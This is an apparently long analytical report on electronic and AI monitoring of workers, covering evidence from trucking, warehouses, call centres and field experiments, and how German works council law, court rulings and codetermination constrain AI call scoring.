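Only two physical lines were behind curtains, so luck may account for some of the gain. The factory still tracked output and faults on those lines electronically, hour by hour, and the workers themselves asked for a large screen showing their progress. They did not mind having their output counted, but they wanted to be free of people who judged how they worked. An AI camera that checks each movement against the official method would bring back the kind of observation that the curtains removed, and make it constant.

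### Hours and speed

American lorry drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Paper logs made this limit easy to evade, so from December 2017 federal law required an electronic device that records driving time. The government expected the change to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested that forecast with data from millions of roadside inspections. Drivers obeyed the hours rules much more often but drove less safely and sped more, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Crashes rose by 11.6% among the smallest operators and by 9% among firms with two to 20 lorries, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. Unsafe driving increased most among small and medium-sized firms that had not used the devices before, which is what one would expect if the devices were the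 cause. Balthrop said only that the rule "did not immediately achieve its goal", which leaves open the possibility of a later benefit.

The likely reason is that most drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who used to drive 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, but recorded only 11, covered 720 miles. With the device, the driver has to stop after 11 hours, or 660 miles. At the average rate of $2.34 a mile given by FreightWaves, the lost 60 miles are worth about $140 a day. A driver can make them up by averaging a little over 65 miles an hour. The law made it much harder to earn more by driving longer hours, but drivers could still earn more by driving faster, which is more dangerous.

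Warehouse employers record workers' pace directly. In December 2024 the US Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of injuries at Amazon. The committee's majority staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also wrote that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider because the industry average includes Amazon.

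Comparisons between companies are weak evidence about tracking, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, their goods and perhaps how carefully they record injuries. An internal Amazon study from 2020, called Project Soteria, which the committee obtained, is more informative. Early in the pandemic Amazon had paused discipline for workers who missed their speed targets, and the study linked the pause to a lower risk of injury. The team recommended making the pause permanent, but managers declined. Amazon called the Senate report factually wrong, said Soteria's analysis was flawed and pointed out that its injury rates had improved since 2019. The pandemic also changed much else in the warehouses, so Soteria is not conclusive even if its analysis was sound. It does suggest that disciplining workers who miss their targets does more harm than tracking their speed.

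### Breaking rules under observation

Restaurant servers stole less when software was looking for theft, but other researchers have found that monitored workers misbehave more. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, by Bonner, Thiel and colleagues, describes a survey of more than 100 employees and an experiment with 200. In the survey, monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks and disregard instructions, according to Fortune (2022). The researchers added the experiment because a survey cannot show whether monitoring causes misbehavior. They conclude that people under surveillance come to feel that whoever watches them is responsible for their conduct, so they act against their own moral standards more easily.

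The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) describes two further studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. The paper contrasts this with supervisors who used the data to give feedback.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment on paid workers, found that checking the quality of work improved it only when the penalties for bad work were harsh. Monitored workers were much less punctual whatever the penalties, so an employer who looked only at quality would have seen monitoring with harsh penalties as a success and missed the lateness. The researchers interpreted the lateness as retaliation for distrust. About 10% of all participants stole, and monitoring did not change that rate.

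Being watched by a machine may also feel worse than being watched by a boss. Jansen (2025), in *Watched but not seen*, surveyed 3,089 employees in the Netherlands. The more heavily their employer monitored them electronically, the more they felt unrecognised, both at work and by society. Monitoring by supervisors or colleagues was not associated with feeling unrecognised at work. Part of the link with electronic monitoring could arise because employers tend to use it in low-status jobs.

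### AI scores in British call centres

The field experiments above used simpler technology than today's call scoring. Most of what researchers know about AI scoring at work comes from surveys and interviews. In November 2025 Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres, and 81.3% of them worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives told the researchers that the ratings can change variable pay by up to 40%. If so, an agent with a monthly bonus of £250 could lose £100 of it.

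Pannini and Benassi describe the software as a considerable source of stress, and money is only part of the reason. Managers and software suppliers usually told staff that the system judged only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also judged tone. Unlike the garment workers, who knew what the scanner counted, workers who saw their scores fall could not find out which criterion they had failed, so they did not know what to do differently on the next call.

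Workers were less hostile to the tools where managers could correct the AI's mistakes. This power was also linked to how fair workers thought the evaluation and rewards were. It wasn't assigned at random, though, so call centres that allow corrections may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain these links. Even where managers could correct scores, workers' representatives often had little say over the system, because management in many call centres consulted them only after deciding to adopt the AI.

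A survey of platform workers in India also suggests that clarity matters, though its evidence is weaker than its conclusions imply. In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) questioned 464 people who delivered food and parcels or drove passengers. Good personnel practices, such as training and fair pay, were linked to better well-being at every level of algorithmic control. They were also linked to better self-rated performance, but less strongly at moderate levels of control. The researchers attribute the weaker link to a "murky middle" in which the software restricts people without letting them see its rules. However, their questionnaire mainly measured how tightly the software controlled workers and hardly covered how clear it was.

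### A pattern with exceptions

Kenyan owners and American regulators both put trackers in vehicles, but only the Kenyan drivers became more careful. The Kenyan app recorded damaging behaviour, and owners who used it also lowered the daily target. The American device recorded hours, while drivers were still paid by the mile. Most of the other results fit the same explanation. Monitoring tends to raise performance when it records what matters in the job and workers have no reason to make up for their lost freedom in harmful ways. It does badly when it misses much of the work, as on the jacket line, or when supervisors use what they see to enforce a method workers know to be worse.

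By this reasoning, AI scoring should work better for a call about a billing date than for one about a dead parent's estate. But a model that reads the whole conversation may capture more of a difficult call than a scanner does of a jacket. No field study described here tests that.

The hospital results don't fit the pattern well. Hand cleaning is a simple task, the badges recorded it directly, and nobody earned more by skipping it, yet the gains faded and then reversed when the badges were removed. The lateness in the spillover experiment is also hard to explain as workers making up for a loss, since people can retaliate simply because they feel insulted. The pattern also leaves open who benefits. A count of picked items measures a warehouse picker's job quite well, but a faster pace may hurt the picker's back. Kenyan owners made more money from drivers who worked longer for the same income.

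The pattern also comes from looking back at finished studies, whereas an employer has to choose before knowing the results. People close to the work can sometimes predict them. In the German bakery chain, dropping checklists helped only in shops where regional managers had said it would. In the phone factory, senior managers were surprised by how many ideas their operators had kept from them, and the idea that raised output most came from a woman on the line.

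## How German works councils constrain AI monitoring

A German employer whose staff have elected a works council must decide some matters jointly with it. Section 87(1) of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the official English text, lists 14 of these matters. Number 6 is "the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" what employees do or how well they do it. It does not mention computers or AI, so its reach depends on how the courts read it.

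### How the courts read number 6

A device falls under the clause if it is able to monitor workers, whatever the employer wants it for. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest court for employment disputes, decided this in 1975, three years after the clause took effect. The case concerned a recorder that logged when production machines ran and when they stood still, which also showed what the operator was doing. The German word *bestimmt* and its translation, "designed", both suggest a purpose, so a literal reading would give the council a say only if the employer installed a device in order to monitor people. *Can the works council act as an employer?*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr, describes the court's test as a departure from the wording of the Act.

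The court bases the test on the purpose of the codetermination right, which is to protect workers' personality rights. Like the Constitutional Court in its census ruling, it reasons that stored data put people under pressure to conform, even if no manager ever looks at the data.

Software counts as a technical device under section 87(1) number 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which sets no minimum amount of monitoring. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied the provision to an attendance list in Excel. However, the device has to do some of the monitoring itself. In 2013 the court found that a manager who checked a travel claim against the distance shown by Google Maps did not need the works council's consent, because the manager did the checking. An employer would need consent to use software that compared every claim with the map.

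Monitoring includes evaluating information as well as collecting it. In a 1984 case, service technicians filled in reports by hand, and a computer turned them into figures on each technician's work. The court held that the computer's evaluation was enough to count as monitoring. Many call centres hold recordings made for another purpose, such as settling disputes with clients. By the logic of the 1984 ruling, running a scoring model over them is a new use that needs separate consent from the works council. According to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington, a newly elected council can also claim its rights over a monitoring system that was running before the election.

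Monitoring does not require a record. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 16/23* (2024) concerned headsets that shop staff wore to talk to each other. Nobody recorded the conversations, and SHRM, an association of human resources managers, notes that the employer could not trace a headset's use to a particular employee. The headsets still fell under number 6 because managers could listen in.

A works council's consent is usually required only if the information can be traced to an identifiable person, though figures for a very small team can be enough if the pressure on the team reaches each member. Hiding names does not by itself remove the requirement if someone can restore them. Anthropic's Smart Reports, for example, would probably need consent even at a firm that never turned names on, because the product can show them.

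The council's right under Section 87 does not apply where legislation or a collective agreement already settles the matter. EU law requires tachographs in most heavy lorries, so a haulage firm's council cannot refuse them, though it can negotiate over any further use of the data. The right is also defensive, as Noerr explains. Once an employer decides to record working time electronically, the council has a say in how. But it cannot force the employer to buy software to judge its members, even if they would prefer that to being judged by their supervisor.

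Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, estimates that 80% of IT applications reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour, which suggests how widely the test applies. Luther, a German law firm, complains that some councils obstruct software merely to exercise their rights. Bitkom, like the textile employers, wants to limit number 6 to data that employers actually use for monitoring. It told parliament in 2023 that the existing rules cover AI well enough without additions.

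### What happens without consent

An employer that starts scoring calls without the council's consent may have to switch the system off. The council can ask a labour court for a preliminary injunction to prevent the launch or suspend a system already running. Since a 1994 ruling, the council has not had to show that the breach was gross.

Individual workers benefit too, because an instruction that the employer gives without the works council's required consent may not bind them. Covington notes that a court could find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on an AI system. A worker who refuses such an instruction still takes a risk, since the court decides only afterwards whether the worker was entitled to refuse.

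These remedies do little about past violations. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), a council can demand that the employer end an unlawful situation, but not that it reverse the consequences. If managers have already withheld bonuses because of unapproved scores, the council can stop the scoring, but the handlers have to claim the money themselves. A council also cannot always challenge a decision because an unapproved system led to it. In *1 ABR 31/23* (2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a council could not refuse consent to a transfer merely because it had never approved the guidelines used to select the employee. A council that learns of an unapproved system late may therefore find that most of the resulting decisions stand.

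### The conciliation committee

A works council cannot use its veto to hold up a system indefinitely. If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both must agree on an impartial chair. If they can't, a labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they resume their discussion and vote again with the chair, who usually has the deciding vote. If one side stays away, the chair and the members present can decide without it. The employer pays for the procedure, including the fees of the chair and of members from outside the firm.

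The committee's award replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach, and it can allow a system the council opposed. Either side has two weeks to ask a labour court to set the award aside on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

Delay usually favors the council, because number 6 sets no deadline for its response and the employer has to wait until the council agrees or the committee decides. By contrast, when an employer wants to dismiss somebody with notice, the council has one week to object, and silence counts as consent under the Act. An employer that has already paid for a year of the software has a reason to compromise early, even if it expects to win in the committee.

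Workers cannot sign away the rights they gain from a works agreement without the council's consent. Either side can end an agreement at three months' notice unless they have agreed otherwise. But where the committee could impose a settlement, as it can under number 6, the old terms continue until a new agreement replaces them. An employer that has promised to use scores only for training therefore can't end that promise by giving notice when business turns bad. This solves much of the commitment problem.

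### Rights that parliament added for AI

In 2021 parliament added the first mentions of AI to the Act, in three places. The most useful change for a council with no technical staff is in Section 80(3), which now treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Councils could already call in an expert at the employer's cost, but they had to show that they needed one, which was hard to do before anybody had explained the system. The two sides still have to agree on the details, in practice the person, the task and the fee, so an employer can slow the process by disputing any of them.

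Section 90 requires the employer to inform the council in good time about plans for working procedures, including the use of AI, and to discuss the effects on staff with it early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. This applies even to AI that cannot monitor anybody, such as a program that plans delivery routes from orders alone. The council cannot use Section 90 to stop the project.

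The third change, section 95(2a), clarifies that guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss still need the council's approval if the employer uses AI to draw them up. Covington gives the example of a tool that filters employees for redundancy. A general assistant that summarises documents would typically not trigger the section.

Some older rights matter at least as much. Section 94 requires the council's approval for general criteria by which the employer assesses staff, and a scorecard of 50 questions is a list of such criteria. If the scores affect bonuses, section 87(1) also gives the council a say over the principles of pay and performance-related rates. Under section 102, the employer must consult the council before every dismissal and give its reasons, and a dismissal without consultation is void. Consultation alone does not let the council block a dismissal,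 but having to give reasons makes it harder for a manager to pass on a software recommendation they cannot explain.

### What a council may not agree to

Section 75(2) requires both the employer and the council to protect the free development of employees' personality. This duty limits a council's power to trade employees' privacy for a bonus, and it also limits what a conciliation committee can impose. In the leading case, *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht struck down a committee's award about an insurer's "workload statistics".

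The insurer had 38 claims offices and thought that some were more productive than others. Under the June 2012 award, software counted the letters each claims handler dealt with, the claims they opened, the calls they answered and their unfinished work. It also recorded the length of calls, the time spent on follow-up work and how often the phone system logged a handler out after an unanswered call. Every week it compared these figures with the average of the handler's group over one, four and 26 weeks. If one of six main figures differed from the average by more than a set margin, often 10% or 20%, the group leader saw it with the handler's name.

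The award contained many of the safeguards that careful negotiators ask for. Only the group leader and the handler could see the handler's figures, and only when those figures deviated from the norm. Managers lost access to the reports after 12 or 26 weeks, and the insurer had to delete all personal data within 400 days. A deviation alone was not supposed to count against anyone. Two lower courts found these safeguards sufficient.

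The Federal Labour Court disagreed in April 2017. It asked whether the monitoring was suitable for a legitimate aim, whether it was necessary and whether the reasons for it justified the harm. The judges accepted that spreading work fairly was a legitimate aim but doubted that the statistics served it, because the software ignored how difficult a claim was and how well the handler dealt with it. Neither side could explain at the hearing how the figures would reveal the causes of a difference. The court accepted, in the insurer's favour, that the statistics were necessary, but questioned why spot checks would not have been enough.

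The award failed because it was disproportionate. It provided for an almost complete record of the handlers' main tasks throughout their working time, with no end date. Deleting the data did not solve this, because the pressure to avoid standing out began again every week. Handlers also could not tell in advance whether they were within the limits. For example, if a handler answers 45 calls a day and four colleagues answer 50 each, the group average is 49 and the handler is about 8% below it. If two of the colleagues leave and their replacements answer 75 calls each, the average rises to 59. The handler, still answering 45 calls, is now 24% below average and appears in the group leader's report.

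The court suggested that a committee could have allowed specific surveys for a limited time, for example only in offices with unusually low or high productivity.

An insurer that wanted AI scoring today could argue that the model scores the quality of a call, which the old software ignored. That would answer the doubt about suitability, but scoring the words of every call, permanently and by name, is at least as close a form of monitoring as counting calls. A court following the 2017 ruling would therefore probably reject the system, though the Federal Labour Court has not yet decided such a case.

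The Court of Justice of the European Union added another limit in December 2024. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets works agreements set more specific rules on employee data, and many German employers had relied on such agreements as their legal basis for processing it. In this case, a company testing the personnel software Workday had transferred staff data to its American parent. A works agreement allowed this for certain data, but the company also transferred other data, such as salaries and private addresses. The chair of the works council sued for damages.

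The EU court ruled that a works agreement must meet the general requirements of the GDPR, including that the processing be necessary, and that national courts must review this in full. Courts do not have to defer to the employer and council, even though they know their workplace. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the claimant 200 euros for losing control over the data. The sum is small, but the principle applies to every handler covered by an agreement on call scoring. The council's agreement no longer protects the employer if one employee persuades a court that the scoring goes further than necessary.

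### An insurer wants to score every call

Suppose an insurer has call centres in three cities, with 700, 300 and 200 handlers. It wants an AI system to transcribe every call, score it against 50 questions and rank the handlers in each team. It wants to keep the scores for two years.

The insurer negotiates with the general works council because one department will run the system for all three sites. Each local council sends delegates to the general council. Delegates have as many votes as their site has eligible employees, so the largest site can outvote the other two.

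**Information.** The insurer must explain the project and hand over the necessary documents while it is still planning. The council will want the 50 questions, sample reports, and lists of who can see scores and which functions the vendor could switch on later, such as rating the handler's tone. If the system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, that law also requires the insurer to inform the council before using it.

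The council asks for a specialist in speech software, who has experienced supervisors score 600 recorded calls without seeing the model's results. Handlers with a strong regional or foreign accent took half of the calls. The model wrongly fails 10% of the good calls in that half and 5% in the other half. If nearly all the calls were good, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a 5-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The council now has a specific objection, which the insurer can take back to the vendor.

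**Negotiation.** The council starts from the position that monitoring of performance and behavior must be ruled out. This position is common among German unions, and an interview published by the metalworkers' union IG Metall is titled *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring*. The insurer answers that it cannot coach employees without knowing who made which mistake. They soon agree that the software will never rate tone or emotion and that the vendor must reduce the accent gap before the launch, but they cannot agree on scores for individuals.

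After four months the insurer declares the talks a failure and calls for a conciliation committee. Each side appoints three members, and they agree on a retired labour judge as chair. The first vote is tied three to three. Because the Federal Labour Court annulled permanent, complete statistics, the chair tells the insurer that a court might overturn an award in its favour. The chair also tells the council that it cannot expect a complete ban on a tool that could improve advice to clients.

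The committee's award, carried by the chair's vote, allows the system to score 20 randomly chosen calls per handler each month for a one-year trial. If a handler deals with 80% of calls properly, a score based on 20 calls has a standard error of 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank twelve colleagues, but a supervisor can still review the failed calls with the handler. For a team of twelve, the sample contains 240 calls and the standard error falls to 2.6 points, which is precise enough to notice that a whole team has misunderstood a new rule. The insurer gets most of what it needs for training, while the great majority of calls go unscored.

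The award might contain the following clauses.

| Clause | What it provides | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The insurer uses scores only to coach handlers and find gaps in training | New uses that nobody negotiated |
| No individual ranking | Reports compare teams of at least ten people, and the software cannot sort handlers by score | Competition based on chance differences |
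| Access | The handler sees a score first, then the team leader; senior managers see only team figures | Personnel decisions by people who have not heard the call |
| Deletion | The insurer deletes transcripts and individual scores after 90 days, and the council can inspect the deletion log | A long record that becomes useful in a crisis |
| Human review | A handler can have a trained person listen to the call, and the score does not count until that person confirms it | Errors in transcription or judgment |
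| No use for dismissal | Scores may not count towards warnings, dismissals or the choice of people for redundancy | Handlers hiding their mistakes |
| Changes | New questions or functions need consent before they go live | Updates that turn the system into a different one |

The dismissal clause is the hardest to enforce. In 2023, in a case about a camera at a foundry gate, the Federal Labour Court held that an employer and works council cannot bar courts from considering evidence, so a handler who deliberately defrauded clients could not count on the clause to keep a recording out of court. The clause can be stronger against ordinary redundancies if the council also has it adopted as a selection guideline under section 95, because section 102 lets the council object to a dismissal that breaches such a guideline. If the council objects and the handler sues for protection against dismissal,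 the insurer must in principle keep the handler at work, on request, until the case ends.

### Where the veto stops

These constraints apply only where there is a works council. Employees can elect one in any establishment with at least five permanent staff who can vote, three of whom must be eligible to stand, but they don't have to. Three employees, or a union represented in the workplace, can call the meeting that starts the process. Annual surveys by the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, found that fewer than one in ten eligible private-sector establishments had a council in the early 2020s. Those with a council employed roughly two in five workers, because large establishments are far more likely to have one. Most private-sector employees therefore have no council that could veto monitoring.

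The works council's right also does not apply when the employer has no access to the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a group works council's request to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. Employees used it in a web browser, through private accounts that they opened and paid for themselves. OpenAI might record what they did, but the employer could not see it, so the court found no monitoring pressure from the employer. An existing agreement already covered the browser. If the company bought business accounts that logged each person's use, it would need the council's consent. Private accounts are therefore the easier way to introduce AI without that consent, but they give the company less control over what staff do with clients' data.

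Number 6 also does not give the council an enforceable say over data protection as such, as the regional labour court in Hesse has held. A council can insist on rules about who sees the scores, because they determine how closely managers can watch a handler, but it cannot force the employer to negotiate about encryption or the choice of server. The employer must comply with data protection law anyway, and section 80 gives the council the task of checking that it does. Many employers voluntarily include encryption and similar matters in an agreement, because these are hard to separate from the rest.

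A local council loses its say when the technology covers the whole company. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 20/21* (2022), a local council claimed a say over Microsoft Office 365, but the court assigned the matter to the general works council because the company used one system and could monitor everyone centrally. In the headset case, the court agreed with the shop's council that headsets are monitoring devices but ruled against it, because the matter necessarily concerned several branches and so belonged to the general council. Most AI services run centrally, so local councils will seldom negotiate about them.

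The most important limit for workers under algorithmic management comes from three January 2026 rulings on couriers at Lieferando, a food delivery platform. Lieferando has coordinators working in an office in its hub cities, but in what it calls remote cities it employs only couriers, who communicate with it mainly through an app. Couriers in several remote cities had elected their own works councils.

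Lower courts disagreed on whether couriers directed by an app can elect their own works council for their delivery area. The labour court in Aachen ruled that they can (Arbeitsgericht Aachen, *Mittels App eingesetzte Auslieferungsfahrer in einem abgrenzbaren Liefergebiet können einen eigenständigen Betriebsrat*, 2024). The regional labour courts of Schleswig-Holstein and Cologne decided the other way. The Cologne court held that a unit must have management to have its own council, and that instructions from an app do not meet that requirement (Simmons & Simmons, *No works council election for app/AI organisations*).

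In *7 ABR 26/24* (2026), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) agreed with the regional courts that the delivery area "K" could not have its own works council. A part of a company can have its own council only if somebody exercises the employer's authority for that part, though that person can work elsewhere. The coordinators in the hub city dealt with sick notes, holidays, shifts, warnings and dismissals for three delivery areas together, and none of them was responsible for K alone. The couriers' side argued that the old definition no longer fits digital work and that a shared interest among the workers should be enough. The judges replied that interests differ within any group and change over time, so they cannot reliably define which workers a council covers. A council also needs somebody on the employer's side to negotiate with.

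The ruling did not settle whether the election in K was void, because the company had not yet proved that the employee who filed the challenge had the authority to do so. Couriers in remote cities can still vote for a works council, because the rulings count them with the hub city or the central operation (Eurofound, 2026). However, the council's members may work in another city and may never have met them.

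The reasoning is sound under the existing statute, since a council with no counterpart could achieve little. But the more of its local managers an employer replaces with software, the less likely each site is to keep its own council, even though number 6 exists to control monitoring by software. A company can also move work out of a council's reach. In a statement published as The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026), the general works council of the Lieferando couriers said that the company planned to shift 2,000 jobs to subcontractors and people the council regarded as falsely self-employed.

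Section 3 of the Act allows a collective agreement to create other structures of representation where they serve employees better. This offers one way around the ruling, but a union must be strong enough to obtain such an agreement. The judges left any change to the definition to parliament. The federal government's promised reform, meant to make AI easier to introduce, concerns a different problem, though Covington thinks it could change some existing participation rights.

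## Whether codetermination changes what employers do

Researchers have looked for the effects of codetermination by following negotiations inside particular companies and by comparing thousands of workplaces with and without workers' representatives. The company studies describe representatives who won strict limits on individual scores. In the largest comparison, employers with representatives were slightly more likely to monitor performance with software, which fits poorly with the view that a veto mainly serves to keep such software out.

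### What representatives won in call centres

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compared call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one German and one Norwegian. Worker representatives at both companies protected workers' privacy and some of their freedom on the job, but drew on different sources of power.

The German company Deutsche Telekom has signed a series of agreements with its works councils. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a paper for the International Labour Organization by Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), describes the main rules. Managers may collect performance data only for groups of at least five employees. Call handlers can see their own figures and choose whether to show them to the team leader, who may not ask to see them. Other rules limit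 when and for how long team leaders can listen to calls. The agreements also prohibit speech analytics that track employees' emotions and the direct introduction of AI coaching apps.

The rule of five hides individuals fairly well. If four handlers score 80 and the fifth scores 40, the team leader sees an average of 72 and has to talk to the whole group to find out what is wrong. But the rule fails if the software can report on overlapping groups. Suppose a team of six averages 75, and the same team without one handler averages 78. The six scores add up to 450 and the five to 390, so the sixth handler scored 60. A council that negotiates a minimum group size also needs someone who will notice the problem of overlapping groups.

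Telekom must consult the works council before it buys new software. A joint committee then decides whether the risk to employees calls for formal negotiations, and an important criterion is whether the software can record data on individuals. This should let a harmless update through quickly while sending a call-scoring system to negotiation, which would partly address employers' complaint about delay. IBM's German works council negotiated a similar screening process in 2020. Under that agreement, IBM may not use AI to make automated decisions about employees without human oversight. It may use AI for training recommendations that only the employee and the direct supervisor see. Uses in between, such as career planning, need further oversight or negotiation.

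In Norway the union had no such veto. Management introduced AI software that increased surveillance, along with video monitoring that recorded workers' computer screens. When the two sides could not reach a compromise, the union complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring broke the law. Management then returned to negotiations, according to *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023). The union joined a task force on AI speech analytics, which limited the tool's use for identifying individuals' performance. Doellgast told Greco that going to the authority seemed less efficient than the German procedure, but that Norway's data protection laws cover every worker, while many German workers have a weak council or no collective agreement.

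Telekom's agreements are weak evidence for the veto's effect because Telekom is an unusual employer. Nearly 80% of its staff belong to a union, and the German state still held almost 32% of its shares in 2022 (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024, *Human-centered AI through employee participation*). It might have agreed to much of this without a legal duty. Amazon's Alexa business is better evidence. Its works council took a dispute to an arbitration board and in 2020 obtained an agreement that keeps managers from using algorithm-generated performance data to promote or dismiss workers. By contrast, representatives in many British call centres had little say.

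Doellgast and colleagues were looking for examples to learn from, so their cases lean towards success. Works councillors at Telekom and IBM thought that the agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about AI, but they were judging their own work. Nor can anyone tell from the text of an agreement whether a team leader has found another way to get the scores.

### Slightly more monitoring where workers have representatives

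*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 21,000 European establishments with at least ten employees. About 27% used data analytics to monitor employees' performance, and about 25% had a union, a works council or another official body of representatives. The study compares establishments in the same country and industry, adjusting for size, age, type of workforce and competition. Those with representatives were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor in this way, and about 3 points more likely to have expanded the monitoring over the previous three years. The result was similar in countries whose law gives representatives special rights over monitoring.

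Employers with worker representatives may differ from others in ways the survey missed, so the researchers also used legal thresholds. In many countries, workers gain the right to a representative body only when their workplace reaches a certain size. A workplace just above the threshold should otherwise resemble one just below it, so a jump in monitoring at that point would suggest that representation was the cause. Among establishments within four employees of the threshold, those above it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have representatives and 4.6 percentage points more likely to monitor workers.

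The two jumps are suspiciously similar. If the threshold affects monitoring only by bringing in representatives, then the effect of having them is 4.6 / 4.6 = 1, meaning that every workplace that gained representatives because of the threshold started monitoring because of them. That is hard to believe when the difference in the wider sample is 3.6 points. Chance may have inflated the jump in monitoring, which was no longer statistically significant in a narrower band around the threshold or among single-site firms. Some countries also impose other duties on firms that reach the same size, which could lead them to buy personnel software. The threshold test is therefore weak evidence that representation causes monitoring, though it gives no sign that representation prevents it.

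Belloc and colleagues explain their result with a model in which workers resent monitoring and reduce their effort. Representatives make the software more expensive to introduce and restrict what managers can do with the data, so the employer benefits less from it. But if workers trust the rules, they resent the monitoring less. The invented figures below show how an employer could still gain overall.

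| Effect of the software on yearly profit | No representatives | With representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Better information about the work | +30 | +25 |
| Stronger discipline | +20 | +12 |
| Effort lost to resentment | −45 | −15 |
| Purchase, installation and negotiation | −10 | −15 |
| Total | −5 | +7 |

The second employer buys the software and the first does not. As in the commitment argument, the council's limits make the software worth having. The researchers also considered a less friendly explanation, that employers facing organised workers monitor more to keep control. The association remained after adjusting for strikes and a bad workplace climate, which is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out.

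The survey asked only whether an establishment used analytics to monitor performance. A manager at Telekom, who sees averages for groups of five, and a manager who ranks every handler by name could both truthfully have answered yes. The result therefore does not show whether representatives made monitoring milder or approved whatever the employer wanted. It does weaken the employers' claim that consent requirements keep the technology out of workplaces.

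German studies that Belloc and colleagues cite have equally mixed results. One found less use of digital technologies in plants with works councils, except where many workers had physically demanding jobs. Another found that works councils made formal performance reviews and feedback interviews more common and raised job satisfaction. This suggests that councils don't oppose assessing workers as such, although a review that a manager has to explain face to face is quite different from a score on a dashboard.

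### Wages, productivity and job quality

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviews studies of workers' representation in company management and finds zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. The evidence does not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability.

The strongest causal evidence comes from a German reform. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of the seats on their supervisory boards for workers, while those founded later did not, unless they grew past 500 employees. Jäger, Schoefer and a colleague compared the two groups, using limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, as a check (Jäger and Schoefer 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). Workers' seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 4%. Companies with worker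 representatives had, if anything, slightly more capital, although some economists had predicted that owners would stop investing. In Finland, which gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, wages rose slightly and labour productivity rose more. Firms did not cluster just below 150 employees, as they would have if they had found the rule very burdensome.

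Little of this evidence is directly about monitoring. One reason Jäger and Schoefer give for the small effects is that workers' representatives are nearly always a minority on the board, so shareholders can outvote them. A German works council negotiating over call scoring is in a stronger position because it has a veto. Jäger and Schoefer's other reasons apply to monitoring as well. Many European employers already listen to staff informally, and industry-wide pay agreements and labour law may already deal with some of the problems codetermination is meant to solve.

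Wages would hardly reflect what workers dislike about monitoring. Jäger and Schoefer list codetermination's effects on subjective outcomes, such as a worker's sense of dignity, among the open questions. The German survey of 29 organisations by Siegel, König and Jörg covered stress, but it was too small to show whether influential works councils reduce it.

### Consent, negotiation and consultation

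Other European countries give workers' representatives rights of different strength over monitoring.

| Country | The representatives' right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Consent to monitoring that affects human dignity, and to many systems that process staff data | The works council's refusal is final on dignity; a conciliation board can replace its consent on data systems |
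| Netherlands | Consent to systems intended or able to monitor attendance, conduct or performance | The employer can ask a court for permission, for example because the refusal is unreasonable |
| Sweden | Negotiation before any significant change to the work | The employer decides |
| Norway | Discussion of monitoring measures | The employer decides, but the data protection authority can find the measure unlawful |
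| France | Consultation, with an expert whom the employer mostly pays for | The employer decides once the consultation is over |

Austrian law is stricter than German law in one respect, because no outside body can approve monitoring that affects human dignity if the works council refuses. Austria's rules on automated processing of employees' personal data date from 1986, and Felten (2024) points out in *Mitbestimmung von Betriebsräten:innen bei der Einführung von KI-Tools* that the underlying statute of 1974 does not mention AI. The Dutch statute expressly contains the suitability test that German judges had to develop.

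French representatives can delay a system but not stop it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's rollout of AI tools because it had begun before the staff committee finished its consultation. The company called this a pilot, but the court held that the rollout had started because employees were already using the tools, at least in part. Once the committee has given its opinion, a French employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative. The suspension still helps the committee by giving its expert time to examine the software before staff depend on it.

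Workers can be well protected even where their rights are weak, if their unions are strong. At the Swedish mining company Boliden, unions and management negotiated over a system that locates workers underground by wifi. They agreed to give each worker an anonymous number. The number may be linked to a name only in an emergency, and a union representative has to enter a password to do it. The password protects workers better than a written promise would, because a manager cannot look up a name alone.

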